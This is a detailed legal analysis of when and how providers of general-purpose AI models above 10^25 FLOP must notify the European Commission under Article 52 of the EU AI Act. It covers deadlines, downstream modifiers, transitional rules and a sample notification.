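| 12 May | The board approves the year's training budget |
| 1 July | The company signs a contract for 8,000 chips |
| 7 September | Management approves the final configuration, with an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5 October | Training starts |
| 10 November | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP |

Budget approval is the earliest point at which a company might know that a model will reach 10^25 FLOP. Recital 112 refers to "considerable planning", and a board that approves money for a named model of a stated size clearly has a plan. But a training budget often covers several models and many experiments, and an amount in euros doesn't show how much compute each will get. The company should keep the budget paper with a note of which models the money was meant for. If the paper lists one model at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the company will find it hard to argue that it didn't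 know when the budget was approved.

The chip contract fits the recital better, because the recital says companies can know in advance due to "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A company that rents 8,000 chips for 60 days to train one model can calculate the run's total compute on the day it signs. But many developers rent chips for years and share them among projects, and some own their data centres and don't reserve anything. For them, the comparable event is the internal decision to give a block of computing time to a particular model. A useful record would be the contract or the internal allocation, along with what the compute was intended for at the time.

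By the time management approves the final configuration, the company has fixed the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips, so it can estimate the training compute well. This date is a weak test, however, because the company decides when to call a configuration final. If every version since July would have used between 1.4 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could foresee crossing the threshold long before it settled the details. It should therefore save each main version, with its date and compute estimate, as well as the approval.

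A company that starts counting the notification period from the first training step is probably late, because the Commission wants the estimate before the run starts. The logs record the exact time of the first step, and until then the company can still cancel without having used any of the compute. But it is the right date to count from only if the company decided to train that same day, which might happen at a small lab with idle chips but is unlikely at a large one. The launch log is still worth keeping because it shows how long before training the company notified the Commission.

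The best reading is that the two weeks start on the first day when the company has decided to train a particular model and can tell from its plans that the model will probably exceed the threshold. For the company in the example, that day is 7 September if it rented the chips for general use and was still considering a much smaller model over the summer. If it rented them for this model, the day is 1 July and the notification is due by 15 July. A company that isn't sure which date applies can avoid the problem by notifying within two weeks of the earlier one.

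Engineers may know the size of a run weeks before the legal department does, and a company probably can't rely on its lawyers' ignorance if it could reasonably have foreseen that the run would reach the threshold. A simple precaution is to require a compute estimate on the form managers sign to approve a large run, and to send a copy to whoever files notifications. The form also records which runs the company expected to stay below the threshold.

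### A duty that starts before the model is on the market

Early notice is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model that is still in training or only planned seems to fit this exclusion. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing or development activity on a model before it is placed on the market.

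Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as leaving planning, pre-training and post-training outside the Act. In *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP interprets the exclusions similarly, saying that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Recital 97 also supports this view, since it says that providers' obligations should apply once the models are on the market.

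If these provisions also governed notification, only a company that continues to train a model it already offers in the EU would ever have to give advance notice, and the AI Office would get almost no early warning. Article 52(1) is also the more specific rule, and courts usually apply a specific rule over a general one when the two conflict.

Duties other than notification also apply before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites Article 55 and the Code of Practice, a voluntary code companies can use to show compliance, as requiring providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks during development. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, but notification can come earlier, before there is a model in the Commission's sense.

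Recital 97 suggests a way to reconcile the provisions. It excludes from the definition models that companies use only for research and development before release, but "without prejudice to" their obligation to comply if they later place the model on the market. On this reading, the duty to notify depends on release. If the company releases the model in the EU, the model then meets the definition and the company is its provider, so the Commission can check whether the company notified on time during planning. A company that never places the model on the EU market hasn't broken the rule by not notifying.

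The drawback is that a company can't know during planning whether the duty will apply. The Commission deals with this by looking at what the company intends. In paragraph 115 of the guidelines, it expected notifications by mid-August 2025 for models that companies had trained, were training or were planning to train "with a view to placing the model on the market". A company that plans a European release and relies on Article 2(8) as a reason not to notify would take a considerable risk for very little benefit.

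### Runs with no decided release

A developer may start a large run before deciding whether to release the model, or whether to release it in Europe. It could argue that it does not yet intend to place the model on the market, so the two weeks have not started. On this argument, the notification would be due within two weeks of the release decision, since the developer will already know the compute by then.

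This argument is plausible for a university or public research institute but weak for a company that sells access to all its earlier models in the EU, because a release there is the obvious reason for spending so much on training. Such a company should notify before the run and mention that it hasn't decided on a release. A company that has ruled out an EU release doesn't have to notify, but it should record that decision before training and treat any change of mind as the start of a new two-week period.

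### Models for internal use

Under paragraph 53 of the guidelines, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if a product or service for others depends on that use, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. A company that uses an unreleased model above the threshold to screen job applicants in Europe would have to notify the Commission. A company whose European service couldn't work without such a model would probably have to do so too.

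It is less clear whether a company must notify the Commission of a model it uses only as a teacher for distillation. Suppose a company trains a model with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it private, and uses it to train a small model that it sells in the EU. The teacher's training compute doesn't count toward the small model, which may stay well below the threshold. But the company couldn't have made the small model without the teacher, so using the teacher is arguably an internal process essential for the product. In that case, the company would have to notify the Commission of the teacher. The Commission doesn't discuss this case, and a company could reply that the finished product no longer needs the teacher.

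It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal use an open question and analyses the arguments on both sides. One argument that it applies relies on the term "putting into service", which covers supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". An AI system is a model with further components, such as a user interface. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. So if a lab's staff in Paris use an internal chatbot based on an unreleased model, the lab may have placed the model on the market.

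Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential for a product or service and don't affect people's rights. This exemption would normally cover the lab in Paris, but the recital ends by stating that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which seems to remove the exemption for models above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission takes a narrower position in paragraph 53, where it lists only internal uses that are essential or affect rights.

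Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo proposes treating internal use as covered by the Act unless this exemption applies, and work before internal use as excluded under Article 2(8). A company that uses a model to develop its next commercial model may have trouble showing that the first model's sole purpose is scientific.

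Pistillo's proposal can't fully settle when to notify, because a company always plans a run before it uses the model. The look-back reading of recital 97 can fill this gap. A company should notify when it plans the run if it also plans to use the model internally in a way that counts as placing it on the market, or if internal use is only a stage before release. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo. A company in that position can't start counting from the release.

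The guidelines give a company a reasonable basis for not notifying the Commission of a model that will only ever be used for research inside the lab. The company should still write down the intended uses and review them regularly, because employees tend to find new uses for a strong model. It could also ask the AI Office whether it needs to notify.

### Cancelled and postponed runs

If a company approves a run on Monday and cancels it on Friday, it no longer has a model that will meet the threshold, so there is nothing left to notify. The Commission seems very unlikely to fine the company for not notifying during that week, although the duty to notify without delay arguably applied. The company should keep a dated record of the cancellation, since otherwise its files will show only an approved run and no notification.

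If the company has already notified the Commission, it should tell the AI Office about the cancellation, even though Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification. Otherwise, the Office would still expect the model.

On the Commission's reading, a company that lets the two weeks pass without notifying and then cancels the training run has still missed the deadline. But if it never places the model on the market, it never becomes a provider in the strict sense, and the Commission would have a weak case and little reason to bring it.

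A company might also stop a run after 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and shelve the model. If it later uses the weights in a new model, the compute used to train them counts toward the new model's total, so the new model is above the threshold from the start. The company has to notify the Commission as soon as it plans to release a model based on those weights.

Postponing a run, unlike cancelling it, does not stop the two-week notification period. If the company moves the start from October to January but still intends to use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it still knows that the model will meet the threshold.

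### Counting the days

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the EU's general rules on time limits. Unless another rule provides otherwise, it applies to acts that the Council or the Commission passes under the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, since amended and renamed the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council adopted the AI Act under that treaty jointly with the Parliament, so the 1971 regulation should apply to the Act.

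*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines, confirms this. Article 12 provides that time limits under the AI Act are calculated according to the 1971 regulation.

Under the 1971 regulation, the day of the event doesn't count, but weekends and public holidays do. If management approves the run on Monday 7 September 2026, the fourteen days start on Tuesday 8 September, and the company has until the end of Monday 21 September to notify the Commission.

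The company should work with 21 September as the deadline. Under the regulation, a period in weeks ends on the same day of the week as "the day which initiates the period", an awkward phrase that could be read as meaning the Tuesday. That reading would move the deadline to 22 September, but the period would then last fifteen days, which is more than two weeks.

If the last day is a Saturday, a Sunday or a public holiday, the period continues to the end of the next working day. If management approves a run on Friday 11 December 2026, the two weeks would end on Christmas Day, so the company has until at least Monday 28 December. It may have longer if the Commission is closed between Christmas and New Year, because the holidays that count are those of the country or institution where the action must be taken.

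The 2026 implementing regulation differs from the 1971 rules in one respect: periods under it start on the next *working* day after the event. This doesn't affect a run that management approves on a Monday. If management approves a run on Friday 4 September, the period would start on Monday 7 September instead of Saturday 5 September, and the deadline would move from Friday 18 September to Monday 21 September.

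It is unclear whether companies can use these extra days for a notification under Article 52. Article 12 refers to time limits under the AI Act in general, but Article 1 limits the implementing regulation to evaluations and fines, and the Commission adopted it under powers that cover only those two matters. The company should therefore notify by the Friday.

Under the same regulation, a document sent digitally counts as received on the day the European Commission sends an acknowledgement. If this rule covers notifications, one that arrives late on the evening of the deadline could count as received the next day. Companies outside Europe should also allow for the time difference, since midnight in Brussels is usually three in the afternoon in San Francisco.

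### What "without delay" adds

The company can reasonably use some of the two weeks to check the estimate, write up the method and get a signature from someone with authority to file. It shouldn't delay the notification to wait for a product announcement or a monthly meeting, or to keep competitors uncertain about its plans.

The Commission asks for little more than the estimated compute and a description of the estimation method, and the company should have both before it starts the run. If it approves the estimate together with the configuration on 7 September, it could probably notify that week. If it needs longer, perhaps because another company supplied the synthetic data and hasn't provided its figures, it should record the reason. The Commission accepts approximations, so the company shouldn't wait for perfect figures.

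Notifying quickly also makes a dispute about the starting date less likely to matter. If the Commission later decides that the two-week period began on 3 September instead of 7 September, a company that notified on 10 September will still have met the deadline, while one that waited until 21 September will have missed it.

### The US proposal of 2024

The United States considered fixed reporting dates instead. In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) on reporting large training runs. Companies would have had to report any run of more than 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to carry out within six months. Reports would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent questions about matters such as security and safety testing, and companies would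 have had 30 days to answer.

Fixed dates avoid most disputes about when a company knew that a run would reach the threshold. On 15 April, a company would have had to list its plans up to 15 October, whether it had made them the day before or a year earlier. The proposal also covered training whether or not the company meant to sell the model, so internal models raised no special difficulty.

On the other hand, fixed reporting dates can let a run start before the company has to report it. A company that decided on 20 July to start training in August wouldn't have had to report until 15 October, when the run might be almost over. Under the EU rule, its notification would be due in early August. The EU rule can also require notice much further ahead, because it has no six-month limit. If the guidelines are read literally, a company that commits in 2026 to a particular run in 2028 already has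 to notify.

The Bureau based its proposal on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes that order as "now-repealed". The Bureau appears never to have adopted its proposal.

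## Longer training, modification by another company, and older models

A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP before training starts does not yet have to notify the European Commission, but the estimate can go out of date. The Commission tells such a provider, in paragraph 31 of its guidelines, to "closely monitor" its "actual and expected compute usage" during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle.

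### Monitoring after a low estimate

The two-week notification period can start as soon as the provider can foresee that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the provider has to track the compute used so far and keep its forecast of the total up to date.

A forecast usually rises because the company decides to train for longer. Say a company planned 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1 × 10^24 of post-training. The model is still improving quickly near the end of pre-training, so on 2 March management approves another 2.5 × 10^24. The expected total is now 1.05 × 10^25, and the notification is due by 16 March, even if the running total won't pass the threshold until April.

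The total can also creep up without any decision. If a run lasts a fixed number of days and the company expected its chips to reach 35% of their peak speed, it might have estimated 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips actually reach 42%, the run will use 1.02 × 10^25. The engineers can see this within days, and the company should notify then. (If the run ends after a fixed number of tokens instead, faster chips just finish earlier and the total stays the same.)

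Article 52 contains no separate duty to monitor, so a provider that kept poor records but stayed below the threshold probably hasn't broken it. But a provider that passed the threshold without noticing is unlikely to be excused, because the Commission considers what the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, these requests show that the Office expects providers to have already checked the criteria for systemic risk.

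A company could sensibly keep a running total of training compute for each model and update it whenever it approves an extension of training, another round of reinforcement learning or a new batch of synthetic data. An alert at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be useful, because adding the 30% margin brings that total to the threshold.

The monitoring continues after release. If a company released a model at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and plans another 1 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning six months later, it has to notify the Commission when it makes that plan. The company would have only a weak objection that the model is already deployed and that recital 111 describes cumulative compute as covering activities "prior to deployment". The recital describes what the total includes but lists no exclusions, and the company will do the new training before it deploys the new version.

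Some companies train their models continuously. Cursor, a coding-software company, trains its Composer models on real user interactions and releases an improved version several times a day, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. No single update would use enough compute to reach the threshold by itself, but a model at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP that uses another 2 × 10^22 a day would reach it in 40 days. A company that intends to continue at that rate already knows the model will reach the threshold, so it should notify the Commission now rather than on day 40.

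### One pre-training run, one model

These additions all count toward the same total because the Commission defines a model broadly. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Any later changes the provider makes, or pays a contractor to make, belong to the same model, whether they come before or after release and whatever name the provider sells the new version under.

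The European Commission explains in its FAQ that providers constantly make small changes to released models, and often do heavier post-training and market the result as a new model. It found no good way to decide which changes are large enough to matter, so for legal certainty it treats all versions from one pre-training run by one provider as one model. Its April 2025 draft would have allowed a provider's own modification to create a new model, according to Orrick's comparison of the draft with the later text.

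Outsiders can't tell from product names how many models a company has. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details.

The rule is also hard to apply when the later training is much bigger than the original run. A lab might pre-train a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and a year later continue from the same weights with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly on new data. On a literal reading of the rule, this is still one model. But the second run also uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities, so the Commission could reasonably treat it as the large pre-training run of a new model that started from old weights. For a recent model, the choice between these readings hardly matters, because the total is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP either way and the lab has to notify. It matters a lot if the original model is old enough to benefit from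 the transitional rules.

### When a new version needs its own notification

If the provider has already notified the model, a new version from the same pre-training run doesn't need another notification. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model first meets the condition, and this model has already met it. However, if the Commission has agreed to take a model out of the systemic-risk tier, a substantial change in the facts requires a new notification.

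The reported compute can become badly outdated as a result. A provider might notify a model at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and later reach 2.6 × 10^25. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines expressly require a correction, since the Commission asks for the estimate that triggered the duty. Sending a short update still seems worthwhile. The provider will have the new number because it has to keep its technical documentation current and reassess the model's risks throughout the lifecycle.

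A new large pre-training run creates a new model, even if the model keeps an old name with a higher version number. The provider has to notify the Commission of the new model if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. A company that separately pre-trains a small, a medium and a large model for one product family has three models, and has to notify the Commission of each one above the threshold.

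It is harder to decide whether a notification covers smaller models that the provider derives from a larger one. A model made by cutting parts out of a notified one clearly descends from the same training run, so the original notification should cover it. A distilled student model that starts from random weights has its own pre-training run, so it is better to treat it as a separate model with its own compute total. If it were treated as the same model, there would be little point in leaving the teacher's training compute out of the student's total.

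The Commission also doesn't say how to count versions that branch off from each other. For example, a provider might train a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then make a coding version and a medical version with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of further training each. Each version took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but if they count as one model, its total could be 1.1 × 10^25. The medical training contributed nothing to the coding version, so the provider should count each branch separately and compare the highest total with the threshold. If it later merges the two versions, the training for both branches counts and it has to notify the Commission.

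### When another company modifies the model

The lifecycle rule covers only the original provider and those working on its behalf. The AI Act doesn't say when a different company that trains the model further, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission says this happens only if the modifier significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

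The test is relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed compute threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission also thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification this large will change the model's systemic risk, so someone else has to assess it.

If a company modifies a systemic-risk model and becomes the provider of the new model, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company has to notify the Commission of it. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than 1 × 10^25 FLOP.

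A company can also create a systemic-risk model by modifying another developer's model that wasn't one. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the company adds 5 × 10^24. That is more than a third of the original compute (2 × 10^24), so the company becomes a provider. The compute behind the existing weights counts towards its model's total, which is therefore 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company has to notify the Commission, but the original developer doesn't, since its own model is still at 6 × 10^24.

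| Original model (FLOP) | Added by the modifier | A third of the original | Total | Does the modifier have to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | No, but it is a provider |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Unclear |

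The last row shows a gap in the rules. The finished model is above the threshold, but neither company is clearly required to notify, because the modifier used less than a third of the original compute and the original developer never trained anything above 10^25 FLOP. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. But the one-third test is only an indication, and the Commission could well decide that taking a model past 10^25 is a significant change in itself. It could also designate the model. A modifier in this position should contact the AI Office before it trains.

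When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to use a third of the original model's training compute. Some now use far more. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says that 85% of the total compute went into its additional training, which is more than five times the compute of the base model. On these figures, Composer 2.5 is above 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24. For the earlier Composer 2, a Cursor employee put the base model's share of the pre-training at about a quarter, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor didn't disclose the base model at first, and its identity became known only after Kimi employees examined Composer 2.

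The Commission doesn't say whether several small modifications are counted together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes this and advises modifiers to keep a running count in case they are. They probably should be counted together when one company makes them all. Otherwise a company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model of 3 × 10^25 in three rounds of 4 × 10^24 and never become a provider. The answer is less clear when three companies each do one round, because none of them has made a large change.

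Orrick also suggests, based on the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, that a company may become the provider by releasing a lightly modified model under its own name. But under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider "only if" it has significantly changed the model. A company that rebrands a model after a little fine-tuning can probably rely on that wording.

It can be unclear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so it may attribute such fine-tuning to the original provider. The original provider would then need to include the fine-tuning compute in its count for that version.

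Under recital 109, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes. If the modified model is in the systemic-risk tier, the company also has the duties of that tier. Its two-week period for notifying the Commission starts as it would for any other provider, so it may have to notify before the additional training begins.

### When the original developer hasn't disclosed its compute

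If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead of a third of that compute. For a systemic-risk model, the figure is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These substitute limits are nearly always stricter than limits based on the original model's actual training compute. For an original model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit falls from 1 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. For one of 6 × 10^24, it falls from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a sixtyfold drop. The original developer loses nothing by withholding its compute figure, so it is up to the modifier to obtain it.

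The easiest way for a modifier to learn the original model's training compute is to ask the provider, preferably before signing a licence. Orrick advises original providers to include reporting duties and audit rights over modifications in their licences, and a modifier that accepts such terms is in a good position to ask for the compute figure in return. If anyone can download the model, there may be no negotiation, but the developer has often published enough information to work out the figure.

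Suppose an open model uses 40 billion parameters per token and its developer says only that it trained on "tens of trillions" of tokens. If the modifier considers 15 to 30 trillion plausible, the formula 6 · P · D gives between 3.6 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the original training, and a third of that is between 1.2 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^24. A modification of 1 × 10^24 is less than a third even at the low estimate, so the modifier doesn't need a better one. If the modification uses 3 × 10^24, the modifier is a provider on any estimate in the range, but the total including the original training could be anywhere from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25. Whether it has to notify then depends on its best estimate of the tokens. If that is 20 trillion, the total is 7.8 × 10^24, which is below 10^25, so it doesn't have to notify.

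Using the lower figure doesn't necessarily require the modifier to notify. A company that adds 1 × 10^23 FLOP to a model outside the systemic-risk tier, whose training compute is undisclosed, becomes a provider under the substitute test and has to write documentation. It has to notify only if the total is above 10^25 FLOP, which is very unlikely with such a small addition unless the original was already close.

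The modifier should keep records of its request to the developer, any reply and its own estimate. The substitute figures apply only if the company could neither get the original model's training compute from the developer nor estimate it. A company that relies on its own estimate may have to show how it arrived at the number.

### Models from before August 2025

Under Article 113, the duties in this chapter applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until a year later, as *The EU AI Act for the Downstream Provider* explains. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes August 2026 as the end of the grace period. That period delayed only enforcement, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

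Companies that had an unreleased systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, whether trained, in training or planned, had only two weeks from that date to notify the Commission. The fourteenth day was Saturday 16 August, so the weekend rule moved the deadline to Monday 18 August.

Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were already on the market have much longer, until 2 August 2027, to take the necessary steps to comply. According to European Parliament Research, the AI Act as amended in 2026 will take full effect only in 2028, but the European Commission gives 2 August 2027 as the date for these older models. Only the EU market counts, so a lab that launched a model in the United States in June 2025 and in Europe that September doesn't get the extra time.

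Because of the lifecycle rule, this transition also covers new versions of older models. For example, a provider might have had a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the EU market since May 2025. If it adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in December 2026 and sells the result under a new name, it is still the same model, and the provider has until August 2027 to notify. The Commission accepts this in its FAQ, where it says that the transitional period may still apply to a "release" happening now.

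If the older model was below the threshold, the provider also seems to have until August 2027 to notify, though this is less certain. Suppose the model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider adds 4 × 10^24 today. Article 111(3) supports the later deadline because it covers all the obligations in the Act, and the Commission applies it to older models throughout their entire lifecycle. However, the model becomes a systemic-risk model only now, long after the duty began to apply, and the provider can easily notify a training plan it has just made. The Commission also describes notification as one of the straightforward obligations, which it expects providers to meet "without any further delay". It would therefore be wise to notify within two weeks, since that takes little effort and avoids a dispute over the deadline.

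A provider would be taking a risk if it applied this to a small model from early 2025 that it now continues to train with ten times the original compute. The Commission could treat the continued training as a new pre-training run, and the provider would then already be late in notifying.

The transition period for older models doesn't extend to other companies that modify them. If a second company adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to an April 2025 model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it creates a new model and places it on the market for the first time. The second company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of being able to foresee this, even though the original provider may still have months left in its transition period.

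The provider of an older model should notify the Commission by 2 August 2027. Article 111(3) requires compliance "by" that date, so the provider shouldn't assume it will get the two extra weeks that companies had in 2025.

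## What the notification must contain, how it is sent and what follows

A notification can be very short. Article 52(1), reprinted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, requires it to include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For nearly every provider, that requirement is the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the provider has to show that the model's training compute is or will be above that figure.

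### What is required and what is only advised

In paragraph 32 of its guidelines, the European Commission asks the provider for the compute estimate that triggered the duty to notify and a description of how it made that estimate. The estimate should be in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. The description should include any approximations the provider used where it lacked precise information. The Commission introduces these two items with "in particular", so it could ask for more, but a provider that supplies both has a good case that it has met the legal minimum.

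| Information | Does the provider have to send it? |
|---|---|
| Compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures | Yes, under the guidelines |
| Estimation method and approximations | Yes, under the guidelines |
| Other assumptions and the uncertainties | No, but the provider has to document them |
| Architecture, data, training techniques, expected tool use | No, but the Commission strongly advises it for a provider that contests the classification |
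| Names of the provider and the model, and a contact | The guidelines don't mention them, but the notification is useless without them |
| Training and release dates | No, but they help the AI Office plan |

A provider that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk must send its arguments with the notification, so it has the same two weeks to prepare them.

The guidelines don't specify how detailed the description of the method has to be. The provider should give the main inputs so that the AI Office can repeat the calculation. Just writing "architecture-based estimate" wouldn't demonstrate anything. A provider that doesn't want to reveal the number of parameters can use the hardware method and give the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation.

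### A model notification

Take the model from the earlier example, with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1.03 × 10^25 in total. Suppose its developer is an invented Canadian company, Quillmere AI, which approved the training plan on Monday 11 January 2027. It could send the following:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Subject | Notification of a general-purpose AI model under Article 52(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
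| Provider | Quillmere AI Inc., Toronto |
| Sender | Quillmere Europe Ltd, Dublin, authorised representative (mandate attached) |
| Model | Quillmere 3 (working title). Pre-training starts on 1 February 2027. EU release planned for 1 June 2027 |
| Requirement | The model will exceed the threshold in Article 51(2). Management approved the training plan on 11 January 2027 |
| Estimate | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
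| Method | Calculated from the architecture. Pre-training: 6 × 100 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 9.0 × 10^24. Synthetic data, including discarded samples: 8 × 10^23. Reinforcement learning, including rollouts: 5 × 10^23. The total before rounding is 1.03 × 10^25, which is greater than 10^25 |
| Approximations | The reinforcement learning figure is a forecast. At half or double the planned amount, the total would be 1.005 × 10^25 or 1.08 × 10^25 |
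| Left out | Evaluations, failed experiments, training of the reward model |
| Contact | Names and telephone numbers of one engineer and one lawyer |
| Date | 14 January 2027, with electronic signature |

The subject line should cite Article 52(1), because providers use the same channel for incident reports and other filings. The European Commission's filing instructions refer to notifications under "Art 51(2) and 52(2)", which looks like a mistake because Article 52(2) covers the arguments against classification.

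A representative that files the notification should attach its mandate. The Commission's 2026 implementing regulation does not require this for notifications, but it does require written proof of authority from anyone who submits observations in a fining case. Attaching the mandate takes little effort and avoids later questions about the representative's authority.

On the model line, the start date of pre-training is more useful than the name. Quillmere may well sell models from the same pre-training run under three names, and the date lets the AI Office match a later product to the notification.

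Quillmere could leave out the date management approved the plan, but including it lets the Office see at once that the notification is on time. A company with a less clear timeline, such as one that signed a chip contract the previous summer, may want legal advice before it gives a single date.

On the estimate line, rounding to two significant figures turns 1.03 × 10^25 into 1.0 × 10^25, which is exactly the threshold, and the presumption applies only above it. The same happens to any estimate between 1.0 and 1.05 × 10^25. A model at 9.97 × 10^24 would also round to 1.0 × 10^25, although its provider has nothing to notify. Quillmere's rounded estimate alone therefore doesn't demonstrate that the model will meet the requirement.

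Quillmere solves this by giving the total before rounding in the method line and adding that it is greater than 10^25. It shouldn't round up to 1.1 × 10^25, because that isn't its estimate. Quillmere needs the third significant figure only to show which side of the threshold its best estimate falls on. It isn't claiming that much precision, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%.

The line on approximations covers the reinforcement learning compute, the one input that Quillmere can't know yet. Halving or doubling the forecast leaves the total above the threshold, so the Office can see that the result doesn't depend on the exact figure. Quillmere knows the synthetic data figure from its logs, because it generated the data before it approved the run.

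Quillmere doesn't have to list what it left out, but the list is worth including because the Commission can then object early if it disagrees with an exclusion. For the same reason, Quillmere states that it counted rollouts, which the guidelines don't mention.

The method line would be shorter with the hardware method. The company that plans to run 8,000 chips for 60 days could copy in its multiplication of chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation. Because the 40% utilisation is a forecast, the company should also say where it comes from, for example an earlier run on the same cluster.

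### What a downstream modifier should add

A company that modifies another developer's systemic-risk model should include the compute for both the modification and the original model in its notification, because the one-third test depends on both. If it adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^25, it should report 1.2 × 10^25 as the estimate and explain in the method statement that a third of the original model's compute is 1 × 10^25. It should also say whether the figure for the original came from the developer, the company's own estimate or the Commission's substitute value.

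If the original model was below the threshold, a company that modifies it must notify the Commission when the combined training compute of the original model and the modification reaches 10^25 FLOP. For example, a company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP should report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and show both amounts.

Paragraph 71 of the guidelines refers to paragraph 31 for the contents of a modifier's notification, but paragraph 31 is about timing. The Commission evidently means paragraph 32.

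### Sending the notification

The European Commission asks providers who need to notify to contact the AI Office at EU-AIOFFICEGPAI-SR-PROVIDERS@ec.europa.eu, and says the Office has practical guidance available. Providers have to submit the notification through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for exchanging confidential documents. Emailing the AI Office alone probably wouldn't count as notifying.

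The Commission's filing page links to technical guidance on using EU SEND but has no form for the notification. (The Code of Practice includes a form, but it is for a model's technical documentation.) The Commission's public pages don't list any contents for the notification beyond the two items in the guidelines. The Office's practical guidance may go further, so a provider should ask for it before drafting the notification, and ideally before approving the training run.

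The Commission's competition department has used EU SEND since 2023 and describes it on the Commission's *EU SEND* page. The platform encrypts messages, checks that files arrive unaltered and keeps a record of each transmission. Users have to register and log in with two-factor authentication through EU Login, the Commission's account system, so a company that first tries to register on day fourteen risks missing the deadline.

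The competition department accepts up to 4 GB per transmission and 100 MB per file, refuses zip files and doesn't open links in the message field. The AI Office may have other limits, but a two-page PDF should fit within any of them. The provider should attach the calculation as a file rather than link to it.

Under the 2026 implementing regulation, documents that companies send to the European Commission digitally need a qualified electronic signature, the EU's most strictly regulated kind. It is unclear whether this requirement, like the regulation's rule on time limits, applies to notifications. Using such a signature is still the safe choice, though getting one can take some days. The regulation also treats a document as not received if the file doesn't open, contains malware or has a signature that the Commission can't verify. The Commission must then tell the sender and give it a reasonable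 time to fix the problem.

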